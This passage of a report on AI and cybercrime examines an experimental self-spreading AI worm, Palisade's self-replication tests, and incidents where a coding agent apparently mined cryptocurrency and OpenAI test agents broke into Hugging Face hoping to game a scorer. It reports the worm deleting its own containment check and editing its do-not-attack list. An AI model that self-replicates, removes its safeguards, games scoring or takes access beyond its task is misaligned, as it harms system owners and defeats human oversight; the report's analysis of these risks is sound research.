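The tailoring in the experiment only helped the worm break in. In Herley's terms, it raised the yield but not the value of each success. The worm stole nothing and demanded no payment, so it had no income to compare with Conti's or Smominru's. The experiment did not test whether the same model could pick out files worth a ransom or negotiate with a hospital.

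### The hardware an AI worm needs

Language models need graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The Toronto worm's model fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, a type that companies buy for data centres at a reported $25,000 to $40,000 each. Ordinary laptops and the cameras and routers that made up Mirai do not have such a GPU.

The worm therefore installs different software depending on the machine it captures. A machine with a suitable GPU gets its own copy of the model. Any other machine gets a small program that sends prompts to a captured machine running the model and acts on the responses. On a captured camera, the model runs on another machine, so Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity quoted in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, overstated the camera's role when he said it becomes "a thinking node". A copy of the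 worm on a camera cannot operate if it loses its connection to every machine running the model.

Unlike WannaCry, the worm therefore has to find suitable GPUs, and it can attack only as fast as those GPUs can process its queries. Each target took hundreds of queries. In the experiment, the number of infected machines rose at a roughly steady rate and then more slowly, whereas infections by Mirai and WannaCry at first kept doubling. One likely reason is that the computing power available to the Toronto worm did not grow as it spread.

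The worm did not steal that computing power either, because the researchers used 30 GPUs outside the test network to process its queries so that they could run all the experiments at once. Five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines but had no GPU attached. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm full control of machines with GPUs. It set up the model and launched a copy of itself that used the model in 22 of 32 attempts, and launched an ordinary copy in 30 of 32.

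So each part worked, but no single run had the worm break into a GPU machine, install its model there and use it to plan the next break-in. The researchers write that "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical". Their results fall a little short of that, and they acknowledge that an attacker's worm might spread more slowly than theirs did if the attacker started with a single GPU.

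They also say that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims supply the computing. The following estimate shows how much depends on that. The 15 runs shared 30 GPUs, so each run had two for a week:

2 GPUs × 168 hours ÷ 20.4 copies = about 16 GPU-hours per copy

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one type of GPU used in its experiments rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At that rate, an attacker who paid for the computing would spend about $16 to $33 per infected machine, or three to six times what CryptoLocker earned from each machine it infected. The estimate is too high if the GPUs were often idle.

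A thief who uses a stolen GPU to spread a worm gives up other uses of it, such as mining cryptocurrency. At TeamTNT's ratio of earnings to computing cost, 16 hours of mining would bring in 30 to 60 cents. Spreading the worm is worthwhile only if the new machines are worth more than that, as servers inside a company may well be.

It is unclear how many GPUs a worm could reach. The Toronto researchers estimate from sales figures that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory. But a large share must be in the data centres of cloud providers and AI companies, and many offices presumably have none, whereas five of the 33 machines in the test network had GPUs. A worm's most promising targets would be clusters that their owners have left open to the internet, like those the ShadowRay 2.0 group hijacked for mining.

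A worm could also avoid the problem by using stolen keys to a commercial AI service, but the company could then cut it off. The researchers chose not to let their worm use stolen keys, to show that it could work without any AI company.

### Palisade's chain of copies

A few weeks before the Toronto paper, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the step that the Toronto team's main runs left out. An agent broke into a server, copied a whole language model onto it and started the model there. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

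The set-up was simpler than the Toronto network. The agent ran on one machine and attacked one other, which hosted a small website with a single, easily exploited flaw. The flaw led to a login for the server. The agent's instructions named the target and the task, which was to break in and copy the model across, but did not identify the flaw.

The researchers tested four open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Agents using the Anthropic and OpenAI models could not copy those models, which stay on the companies' servers, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

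| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
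| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The rates in the last column exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures would cut GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15% and the largest Qwen model's from 19% to 7%. Excluding refusals is reasonable for the Qwen models, since anyone who has a model's files can retrain it to stop refusing. It is harder to justify for Claude and GPT, because their refusals are among the obstacles a criminal would face.

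The jump from 6% to 81% in nine months got the most attention. It came from the newer models being much better at the steps after the break-in, which were moving a very large set of files and getting complicated software to run on an unfamiliar machine. Claude Opus 4 had already gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36. GPT-5 logged in to the target in 45 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy. The hacking was too easy for this experiment to show whether the models had also improved at it.

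Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. In the most realistic trial, they started the smallest Qwen model on a rented machine in Canada and gave it one prompt. It broke into a server in the United States and installed itself there. That copy spread to a server in Finland in the same way, and the next copy spread to one in India, each time through a different flaw. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped the last copy before it spread further.

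The researchers made the next target reachable at the same name from every machine, so no copy had to look for a victim. It is also a little surprising that the whole chain succeeded. If each hop worked a third of the time, as in the main test, three in a row would work about 4% of the time. Either this run was lucky, it was one of several, or its hops were easier than those in the main test.

Palisade also published a simulator based on its measurements. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that in the simulator, Opus 4.6 made 13,000 copies in 12 hours. The number of copies therefore doubled about every 53 minutes, compared with an initial doubling time of 75 minutes for Mirai. The simulator assumes an endless supply of targets as weak as those in the experiment, each with a powerful enough GPU, and Palisade describes the result as an upper limit.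 In the Toronto experiment, where the worm had to find its targets and some were difficult, infections did not double at a steady rate.

### Planted flaws and missing defenders

Outside experts mostly accepted that the worms worked but doubted that they would work on a real network, mainly because the researchers had planted the weaknesses. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that the Toronto test network was "target-rich".

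The Toronto worm made about 66 attempts per run, and a third succeeded. If only one machine in ten had had a usable weakness, the same number of attempts would have given it about two machines in a week instead of 23. This estimate is rough, because the worm might give up sooner on machines without a weakness, and with more GPUs it could try more machines. But the result depends heavily on how common weaknesses are, and every machine in the experiment had one.

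The Toronto researchers acknowledge this in their list of limitations. They explain that they wanted to find out whether a model could reason its way into varied machines, and that outdated software and poor settings are widespread in real companies. Attackers do use weaknesses of each kind the researchers planted, which is a good defence of choosing those weaknesses but not of planting one on every machine.

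Another objection was that the network had no antivirus software, active firewalls or monitoring. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing company Dvuln, told Goldman that such defences could dramatically change the outcome. Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, a security company that specialises in AI threats, said in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) that AI systems "do weird stuff, and that can trigger security defences". The failure rate in the Toronto runs supports him, since defenders could notice any failed attempt.

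The Toronto team agrees that its worm is conspicuous. It left the same traces on machine after machine, and the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding. They warn that a criminal would not be so restrained. That is probably true, but hiding is a separate skill, and they did not test whether the model has it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of hidden compromises in AI agents, describes the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden.

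The largest model in the Palisade study takes up about 119 gigabytes. In the Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that copying a full language model is not like copying a small worm. Other experts expected that much traffic to look suspicious on a monitored network. Air and colleagues reply that companies doing AI work move files of this size all the time, and that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder. The first reply is strongest for exactly those companies that own GPUs suitable for running the models.

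The objection applies less to the Toronto design, in which only the GPU machines need the model. O'Reilly, who raised the objection about that worm, expects the defenders' advantage to shrink as models get smaller.

Some experts were more worried. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, called the Toronto worm "bigger than Mythos", the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had led the company to restrict its release two months earlier. He argued that smaller models that anyone can download can now find and exploit flaws well enough to drive a worm. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, told The New York Times that defending against such a worm would take "a perfectly secure system". But his team's paper recommends dividing a network into sections so that a captured machine can reach only a few others. In the test network every machine could reach every other,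 and the team says in its published answers to common questions that even basic divisions would greatly limit the worm.

### Shutting down a worm that edits itself

A run that the Toronto researchers left out of their averages shows how hard such a worm might be to remove. They had accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm, which found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread unusually fast. After 80 hours the researchers shut down the copies but missed one, which used the passwords to spread through the network again. A real company could have slowed the second wave by changing its passwords, but it would first have had to know which ones the worm had.

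The worm also changed its own code several times when a restriction blocked it. The researchers had given it a list of addresses not to attack, and it sometimes removed an address from the list and then attacked the machine there. They had also built in a check to stop it from starting outside the laboratory, but the check wrongly blocked some copies inside the laboratory, and the worm deleted it. Nothing escaped, because the barriers that contained the worm were outside the machines it could control. But a kill switch inside the program, like WannaCry's, would not reliably stop a worm that can edit its own code.

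The Toronto researchers said in June that their worm had never run outside the test network. Mousicos (2026) writes in *AI Worms* that by October, Anthropic had identified AI worms as a new threat.

The researchers chose the aim in both experiments. Palisade's instructions told the agents to copy the model, so its success rates measure whether they can do it when told to, not whether they would do it unasked. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the success rate in its own similar tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

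## AI agents that took resources nobody told them to take

In every criminal case so far, a person chose to steal, even when a program or an AI agent did most of the work. But in two incidents that became widely known in 2026, AI agents had been given tasks and, as far as anyone has shown, nobody had asked them to steal. In one, a coding agent apparently used its developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. In the other, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

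### ROME and the firewall alerts

ROME is a coding agent built by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. It writes programs and runs commands inside a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from other systems. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical paper describing ROME, mostly covers training methods. One of these was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

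Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of rule violations by the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a badly configured network control or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started those actions itself.

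According to the paper, the agent diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. It also opened a connection to an outside computer that could let someone there get past the firewall. The agent's tasks didn't include either action, and neither was necessary to complete them.

The matching times are good evidence that the agent's own commands caused the traffic, but they do not rule out that a person was behind those commands. The team built many of its training tasks from public code and discussions, where someone could have planted instructions for an AI to find. The researchers say the task prompts did not call for mining, but they do not say whether they checked the other text the agent read.

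In response, the team reviewed its logs, sorted the unsafe behaviour into categories and wrote new training examples. Some examples paired an ordinary coding task containing a trap, such as a chance to finish faster by changing protected system files, with a demonstration of how to do the task safely. Axios (*This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*) and Live Science (*An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*) reported that the team also tightened ROME's restrictions. The paper's account of the incident mentions only the training data, which is surprising if the agent had acted outside its sandbox.

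### What the paper leaves out

The paper came out on 31 December 2025, but few people noticed the incident until March 2026, when the head of another AI company posted the passage online. The passage is only a few paragraphs long and does not give:

- the wallet that was to receive the coins, or the currency
- whether the mining earned anything
- how many processors the agent used, or for how long
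- what task the agent was working on, or what it wrote in its reasoning beforehand
- why the behaviour arose.

Alibaba and the paper's lead author did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

It is not certain that the agent was ROME. Readers discussing *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the passage appears in the section on preparing training data. Other models, including Claude and a larger Alibaba model, produced some of that data by working through tasks for ROME to learn from. However, the paper also says the behaviour arose during reinforcement learning, which would suggest that the agent was ROME.

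One reader quoted a follow-up statement, apparently from Alibaba, that gives a much milder account. In that account, a model was asked to find out why a server's processor was unusually busy, and it simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious program to investigate. This would explain why a coding agent was involved with mining, and it would mean that the agent wasn't trying to gain anything.

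The statement is hard to reconcile with the paper. According to the statement, monitoring caught the model immediately and nothing outside the sandbox was affected. But the paper describes repeated alerts that the team at first blamed on other causes, a connection to an outside computer, and higher computing bills. The two accounts may describe different episodes, or one may be wrong.

### The same act as cryptojacking

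If the paper is right, ROME did much the same thing as Smominru, at its own developers' expense. But Smominru's operators chose to make money this way, and the coins went to their wallets.

The most useful missing fact is therefore where the wallet address came from. If the wallet belonged to an employee or an outsider, this was an ordinary crime committed through an AI agent. If the agent created a new wallet and saved the key, that would be fairly strong evidence that it was trying to get money. If it used an address from its training data, as JADEPUFFER's agent may have done in its ransom note, it was probably copying an example mining program and had no use for the coins.

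The Block inferred that the agent had apparently decided more computing power and money would help with its tasks, but the paper does not make that claim. It calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use", and "instrumental" can mean that the agent mined as a means to some end or only that mining was a by-product of using tools. Some readers also thought a language model had drafted the passage, in which case the word choice may mean little.

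Mining would also have been a poor way to get computing power, because the agent already had GPUs and mining uses their capacity. At TeamTNT's ratio of earnings to computing cost, an agent that mined with a dollar's worth of rented computing would earn enough to rent about two cents' worth more. So mining would make sense only for an agent that wanted money for something else.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

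In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to obtain a secret code called a "flag". OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

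OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and three outside researchers published their own after spending six days at the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

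The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained passwords and keys for its systems, some private data and four private collections of code. They were looking for information about the test, not money.

Many of the tasks could not be done as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Within hours, agents worked out how to calculate the flags without using the flaws, but they expected the scoring software to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained that way. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain the scorer's code or records of earlier attempts, which might show them how to fool the scorer.

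The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer checked how they had got the flag. An agent could have submitted the calculated flag and received full marks, so they did not need to break into Hugging Face and steal from it.

Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. It announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July.

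| | Smominru | ROME | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose to take something | The operators | The agent, by the team's account | The agents |
| What they took | Computing power | Computing power | Passwords, code and data |
| What it was for | Money | Unknown | Passing a test |
| Who gained | The operators | Nobody, as far as is known | Nobody |

### A criminal's aim and an agent's side-goal

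Criminals run their operations for money, whereas an agent pursues a side-goal while working on a task that somebody else set. In an everyday example from Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class, and it used a flaw in the booking system to cancel a stranger's place. Axios concluded that in dozens of such incidents, people had set the objective and the agents had improvised the means.

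This difference removes some of the obstacles that limited earlier thieves. GameOver Zeus depended on money mules, and Mirai's creators had to find and manage customers. An agent that steals a password to open a file can use the password directly, without turning it into money. Herley's targeted attacker has to choose victims worth robbing, but an agent has reason to take even a stranger's place in a fitness class when doing so helps it complete its task.

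Police cannot arrest an AI agent, and a fall in the price of what it steals would not discourage it. But the people who run it are usually much easier to find than a botnet's operators, and they can change its task, permissions or training. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, quotes Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, who argued that responsibility lay with the people who had designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and let it continue after warning signs. OpenAI had found and shut down an earlier break-in by its agents on 5 July, then resumed the tests two days later without the responsible managers realising that agents had been using a message board.

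### Side effect or general drive

Both incidents may have been side effects of training toward a goal. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, including steps nobody intended, and a model carries those habits into new tasks. Another possible explanation is that the agents have a general drive to gain resources. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked ROME to an old worry among safety researchers about "convergent instrumental goals", the idea that capable systems will tend to seek money, computing power and access because these help with almost any aim.

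The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Side effect of training | General drive |
|---|---|---|
| When agents take resources | Mostly when the task is hard or blocked | On easy tasks too |
| What they take | Whatever seems to help with that task | Things with many uses, such as money |
| If it turns out not to help | They lose interest | They keep it and look for more |
| If people change the rewards or instructions | The behaviour changes a lot | It changes little |

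Most of the evidence from OpenAI fits the first column. Only 22% of the test's tasks had never been solved, but they made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of that gap may be because agents with easier tasks finished before they found the board. One of the main coordinators also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once the agents it had assigned found no connection to the test programs.

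After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems during the same test. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and software that come with OpenAI's products could reduce that rate more than 100-fold. A strong general drive should be harder to switch off than that, although the model could also be hiding it or have fewer chances to act on it.

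The agents' stated motives are less clear-cut. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted a solution or records of earlier attempts. But 66 also showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or passwords, and 44 were exploring to see what they could find. One agent remarked that general capabilities could be useful to its "peer community". The researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they worried that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, took too charitable a view of the agents.

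Some agents gave up their own chance of passing by running experiments that could end their runs or wreck their tasks, so that the group could learn how the scorer worked. This is compatible with wanting resources for the group, but not with wanting above all to keep their own.

The two explanations could both be true, because training can turn a side effect into a general habit. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common during the training that produced the research model. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular date, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the date and received a reward. A model that is rewarded this way many times may learn to start any difficult task by getting more access. Its behaviour would look much like a general drive, even though it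 came from particular rewards that people could change.

There is much less evidence about ROME. Mining has no obvious use in a coding task, which seems to favour a general drive to acquire resources. But the team's training system gives each attempt a single score, so a pointless step in a successful attempt can earn credit along with the useful ones. Live Science suggested that the idea of mining might have come from ROME's training data. The irregular alerts would fit either an agent that occasionally started a miner for no purpose or one that was trying to earn money and rarely got the chance.

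Better records would help to separate these possibilities. METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has urged AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even at OpenAI, the outside researchers' agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The ROME team had logs showing the agent starting the suspicious commands. The text just before those commands might show what the mining was for, but the paper does not quote any of it.

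## What generative AI adds to the earlier record

This table compares the main cases from before and after generative AI. "Unknown" means nobody has published the answer. The table excludes NotPetya because its makers wanted to destroy data, not to acquire anything.

| Case | How it spread | Human work | Income | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus (2011–14) | Spam and an exploit kit from suppliers | Over 50 members, operators for most large thefts, money mules | Victims lost over $100 million; the group's share is unknown | Investigators took over its network |
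| CryptoLocker (2013–14) | Mostly through GameOver Zeus | Building, upkeep, laundering | About $3 million | The same operation |
| Mirai (2016) | By guessing factory passwords | About 19 seconds a device, then customers | Unknown; the authors' next botnet earned $90,000–$180,000 | Its authors gave it up; copies continue |
| Smominru (2017–19 or later) | EternalBlue, mostly from its operators' own machines | Upkeep | $2.8–3.6 million by early 2018 | Unknown; a wallet ban slowed it |
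| WannaCry (2017) | By itself, with EternalBlue | Perhaps 3–25 months of building, plus the NSA's work | $86,000 | A kill switch, then patches |
| LockBit (2019 onwards) | Affiliates broke into each victim | 194 affiliates at its height | About $120 million by early 2024 | Police, though a remnant survived |
| Conti (2020–22) | Intruders broke into each victim | About 100 staff, 200–570 hours a victim | $180 million in 2021 | Breakup after a leak |
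| ShadowRay 2.0 (2025) | From one exposed AI cluster to the next | Revising code, probably with a language model | Unknown | Unknown; code-hosting sites removed its accounts |
| Claude Code extortion (2025) | An agent broke into networks it had scanned | One operator, perhaps 21 hours a victim | No payment reported | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| ROME (2025) | Did not spread | None known | Unknown | Its developers noticed and retrained it |
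| JADEPUFFER (2026) | An agent used an old flaw and a password | Choosing the target, probably supplying the password | No payment known | Unknown |
| Toronto worm (2026) | By itself, in a laboratory | Building only | None intended | The researchers ended each run |
| OpenAI's agents (2026) | Through stolen passwords and keys | Nobody directed the break-in | Passwords, code and data, but no money | Their runs ended, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |
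| 3AM school attack (2026) | Unknown | An affiliate, probably with a model's help | Unknown | Unknown |

### Many victims, or a lot from each

Before generative AI, automated attacks could reach hundreds of thousands of machines but earned criminals very little from each one. To earn a lot from each victim, criminals needed skilled people to carry out the attack.

| | Income per victim | Income per hour of work |
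|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | $0.37 | $20–$170 |
| The Mirai authors' click-fraud botnet | $0.90–$1.80 | about $85 |
| Smominru | $5.30–$6.80 | about $200 |
| Conti in 2021 | $90,000–$260,000 | $180–$900 |

Conti's figures come from dividing its $180 million by 700 to 2,000 victims, and by a year's work for 100 people. The lowest hourly figure is based on the assumption that the core group kept only a fifth of the ransoms. Conti earned at least 240,000 times as much per victim as WannaCry did, but at most 45 times as much per hour. The hours in every row are partly guesswork, but that can hardly explain the contrast between the columns. Economists would expect a pattern like this if criminals can move between the two kinds of crime, since a method that paid far better for the same hours would attract imitators.

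The group behind GameOver Zeus used mass infection to find rich victims, then skilled operators to rob them. The criminal who extorted 17 organisations with Claude Code worked in a similar order, except that an agent did most of the operators' work.

That agent and the others in the table reduced the labour, but the effect on income is unclear. The ShadowRay 2.0 group mined an unknown sum, and nobody has reported that any of the other AI cases earned money. Some of the missing figures may emerge later, as outsiders learned Conti's costs from a leak and the income of Mirai's creators from court papers, in both cases more than a year after the crimes began.

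### Where AI saves labour

| Step | Before generative AI | What AI can do | Sign of a gain for criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Specialists found them; most criminals bought, stole or copied exploits | Find flaws and write exploits | Strong in tests, absent from the cases above |
| Getting in | Programs sufficed for shared weaknesses | Tailor the attack to each machine or person | Strong in the laboratory, some in real attacks |
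| Exploring networks | Skilled intruders | Read results, correct errors, choose the next step | Visible in real attacks |
| Negotiating | People following a rough script | Read stolen files, set a price, write the note | None |
| Cash-out | Mules, exchanges, launderers | Unknown | None |
| Upkeep | Mostly people | Revise code faster | Suggestive but unmeasured |

AI has improved most at finding software flaws and turning them into exploits. Halstead and Righetti trace this change through Anthropic's models. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, but it was poor at exploiting them. Several hundred attempts on flaws in Firefox, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits, which worked only in a test version without some of the browser's defences. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April, produced 181 working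 exploits from the same Firefox flaws. It also wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

Yet few of the criminals in the table are known to have found their own flaws. Mirai's first version needed only passwords, WannaCry and Smominru used an exploit stolen from the NSA, and the ShadowRay 2.0 group and JADEPUFFER's agent used flaws that were already public. So AI's largest technical gain is in finding flaws, a step that most of these criminals skipped. It could still help them, because they would no longer have to wait for a leak like the Shadow Brokers', and companies would have less time to install patches.

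Older automation could break into many machines that shared one weakness, and AI helps when the weaknesses differ from machine to machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports that the Toronto worm took control in 52% of attempts against published flaws and 55% against faults such as a badly configured service, counting each machine equally. An older program could carry exploits for the published flaws, but would have struggled with faults that vary between machines. The worm did about as well without security testers' ready-made attack tools. It succeeded less often, between 34% and 49% of the time, against websites and Windows machines and in attacks that relied on stolen passwords.

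A ransomware crew saves little at this step, because access to a company's network already costs only a few hundred dollars. AI may matter more to amateurs who send deceptive emails. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated AI's effect on nine kinds of attack and found the largest increase in a scam where a lone amateur gets into a company's email by phishing and changes the bank details on an invoice.

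Generative AI most clearly saves labour inside the victim's network, where ransomware crews relied on skilled intruders. The agents in the 2025 extortion campaign and the JADEPUFFER attack chose steps and corrected their own errors, and a model probably did some of this in the 3AM attack. Nine security experts in the study by Murray and colleagues disagreed about how useful such help is. Some argued that success at this stage depends mainly on how well the victim has set up its defences. Others replied that most smaller companies set theirs up badly, and that speed helps an intruder at this stage, when the risk of detection is high. They also noted that an AI working by trial and error might set off alarms.

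Opinions differed more on whether AI would help with negotiation. An AI might find more damaging documents in the stolen data, or write better threats for a criminal with poor English. But a victim's decision to pay often depends on company policy, and police have professional negotiators. One argument was that recent training has concentrated on coding and mathematics, so a model that is excellent at hacking may not be much better at persuasion. LockBit's affiliates in 2025 already had good software and a practised extortion routine, but most earned nothing. Claude's carefully priced ransom notes may have done better, but there is no evidence that they did.

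Nobody seems to have measured AI's effect on cash-out. The model by Murray and colleagues ends when the victim pays, so it leaves out laundering. The greatest saving in cash-out came earlier, from cryptocurrency, which let CryptoLocker's makers collect ransoms without money mules. Conti still had trouble converting its cryptocurrency to cash, and language models do not obviously solve that problem.

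Generative AI is more likely to save time on upkeep, because much of that work is writing code and answering messages. The ShadowRay 2.0 group probably used a model to revise its programs, but how much time this saved is unknown. Dealing with customers took up much of the time of Mirai's creators, and no one has documented a criminal service that does this work without people.

AI can also add work at the building stage. The Toronto researchers' small model kept making errors when installing itself on unfamiliar machines. The researchers wrote special tools for installation, and the worm then copied itself successfully to 88% of the machines it captured. They also divided each attack into phases and gave the model technical notes as needed. In effect, skilled people did much of the work once, in advance, as the people who wrote older worms had.

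### What AI does to a ransomware crew's results

For ransomware, Murray and colleagues began with a crew of about ten people who have roughly $1 million and rent their software from a larger group. The crew attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in their websites. Drawing mostly on published figures, the researchers estimated the damage from all such crews without AI:

10 crews × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% success × $815,000 = about $100 million a year

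The $815,000 is the average damage from a successful attack, including $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom. The ransom figure assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Each crew would therefore collect about $2.1 million a year. For ten people working full time, that is about $105 an hour each before costs, which is within the range of the earlier cases.

Murray and colleagues then estimated how AI would change these numbers. The nine human experts gave estimates only for this kind of ransomware attack. For every kind of attack, the researchers also collected estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the roles of five security specialists with different backgrounds. Each estimate assumed an AI that could solve particular tasks in two hacking tests. One assumed level of ability matched the best models of October 2025, and another matched an AI that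 could reliably solve every task.

The table gives the simulated experts' most likely values for the main steps of an attack.

| Chance of success at each step | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running the attacker's code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
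| Locking the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Getting paid | 30% | 34% | 30% |

Multiplying the success rates of the five technical steps gives an overall rate of 11% without AI, 18% with the AI of October 2025 and 23% with the stronger AI. This estimate is crude because multiplying the most likely value for each step does not generally give the most likely overall rate, and because it leaves out some easier steps. But it suggests AI would roughly double the share of attacks that work technically, while barely changing the share of victims who pay.

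The baseline also limits what any AI could add. If every technical step in the table always worked, the crew's success rate would rise about ninefold. If every victim paid, its income would rise 3.3-fold, more than from perfecting any other single step, but the simulated experts estimated that AI would have almost no effect on whether victims pay.

The simulated experts' most likely figure for yearly damage was about $103 million with the AI of October 2025 and $196 million with the stronger AI. The ranges were very wide, from $9 million to $1.7 billion for the weaker AI. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten. The two groups' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of each other on average. They disagreed mainly about quantities, such as how many more criminals would attack and how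 often.

More ransomware attacks may not bring in proportionally more money. In 2025, claimed victims rose by 50% while total payments fell by 8%. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attacks by the average result, which treats every additional attack as equally profitable unless the experts lowered their payment estimates to allow for the extra attacks. Some of the human experts also thought that technical skill was not the main barrier to becoming an affiliate, because a newcomer needs a ransomware group's trust and a name that victims fear.

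The AI of October 2025 reduced the expected damage from two of the nine kinds of attack, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought the tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the drop came from the method, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very large losses. The study found no clear sign that AI would help ransomware crews move up to larger companies. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than those they treated as current.

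### What AI does to the risk of large worms

Halstead and Righetti asked how much damage worms would do if AI removed the need for a rare exploit like the one behind WannaCry. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed security experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents.

The survey described a study at the end of 2025 in which 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full time for three months, developed an elite exploit with AI's help. In this scenario, anyone could download the AI, and it had no safeguards. Respondents compared this scenario with one in which AI stopped improving.

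| Median answer, for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, without the advance | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same chance, with the advance | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without the advance | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage, with the advance | $67 billion | $33 billion |

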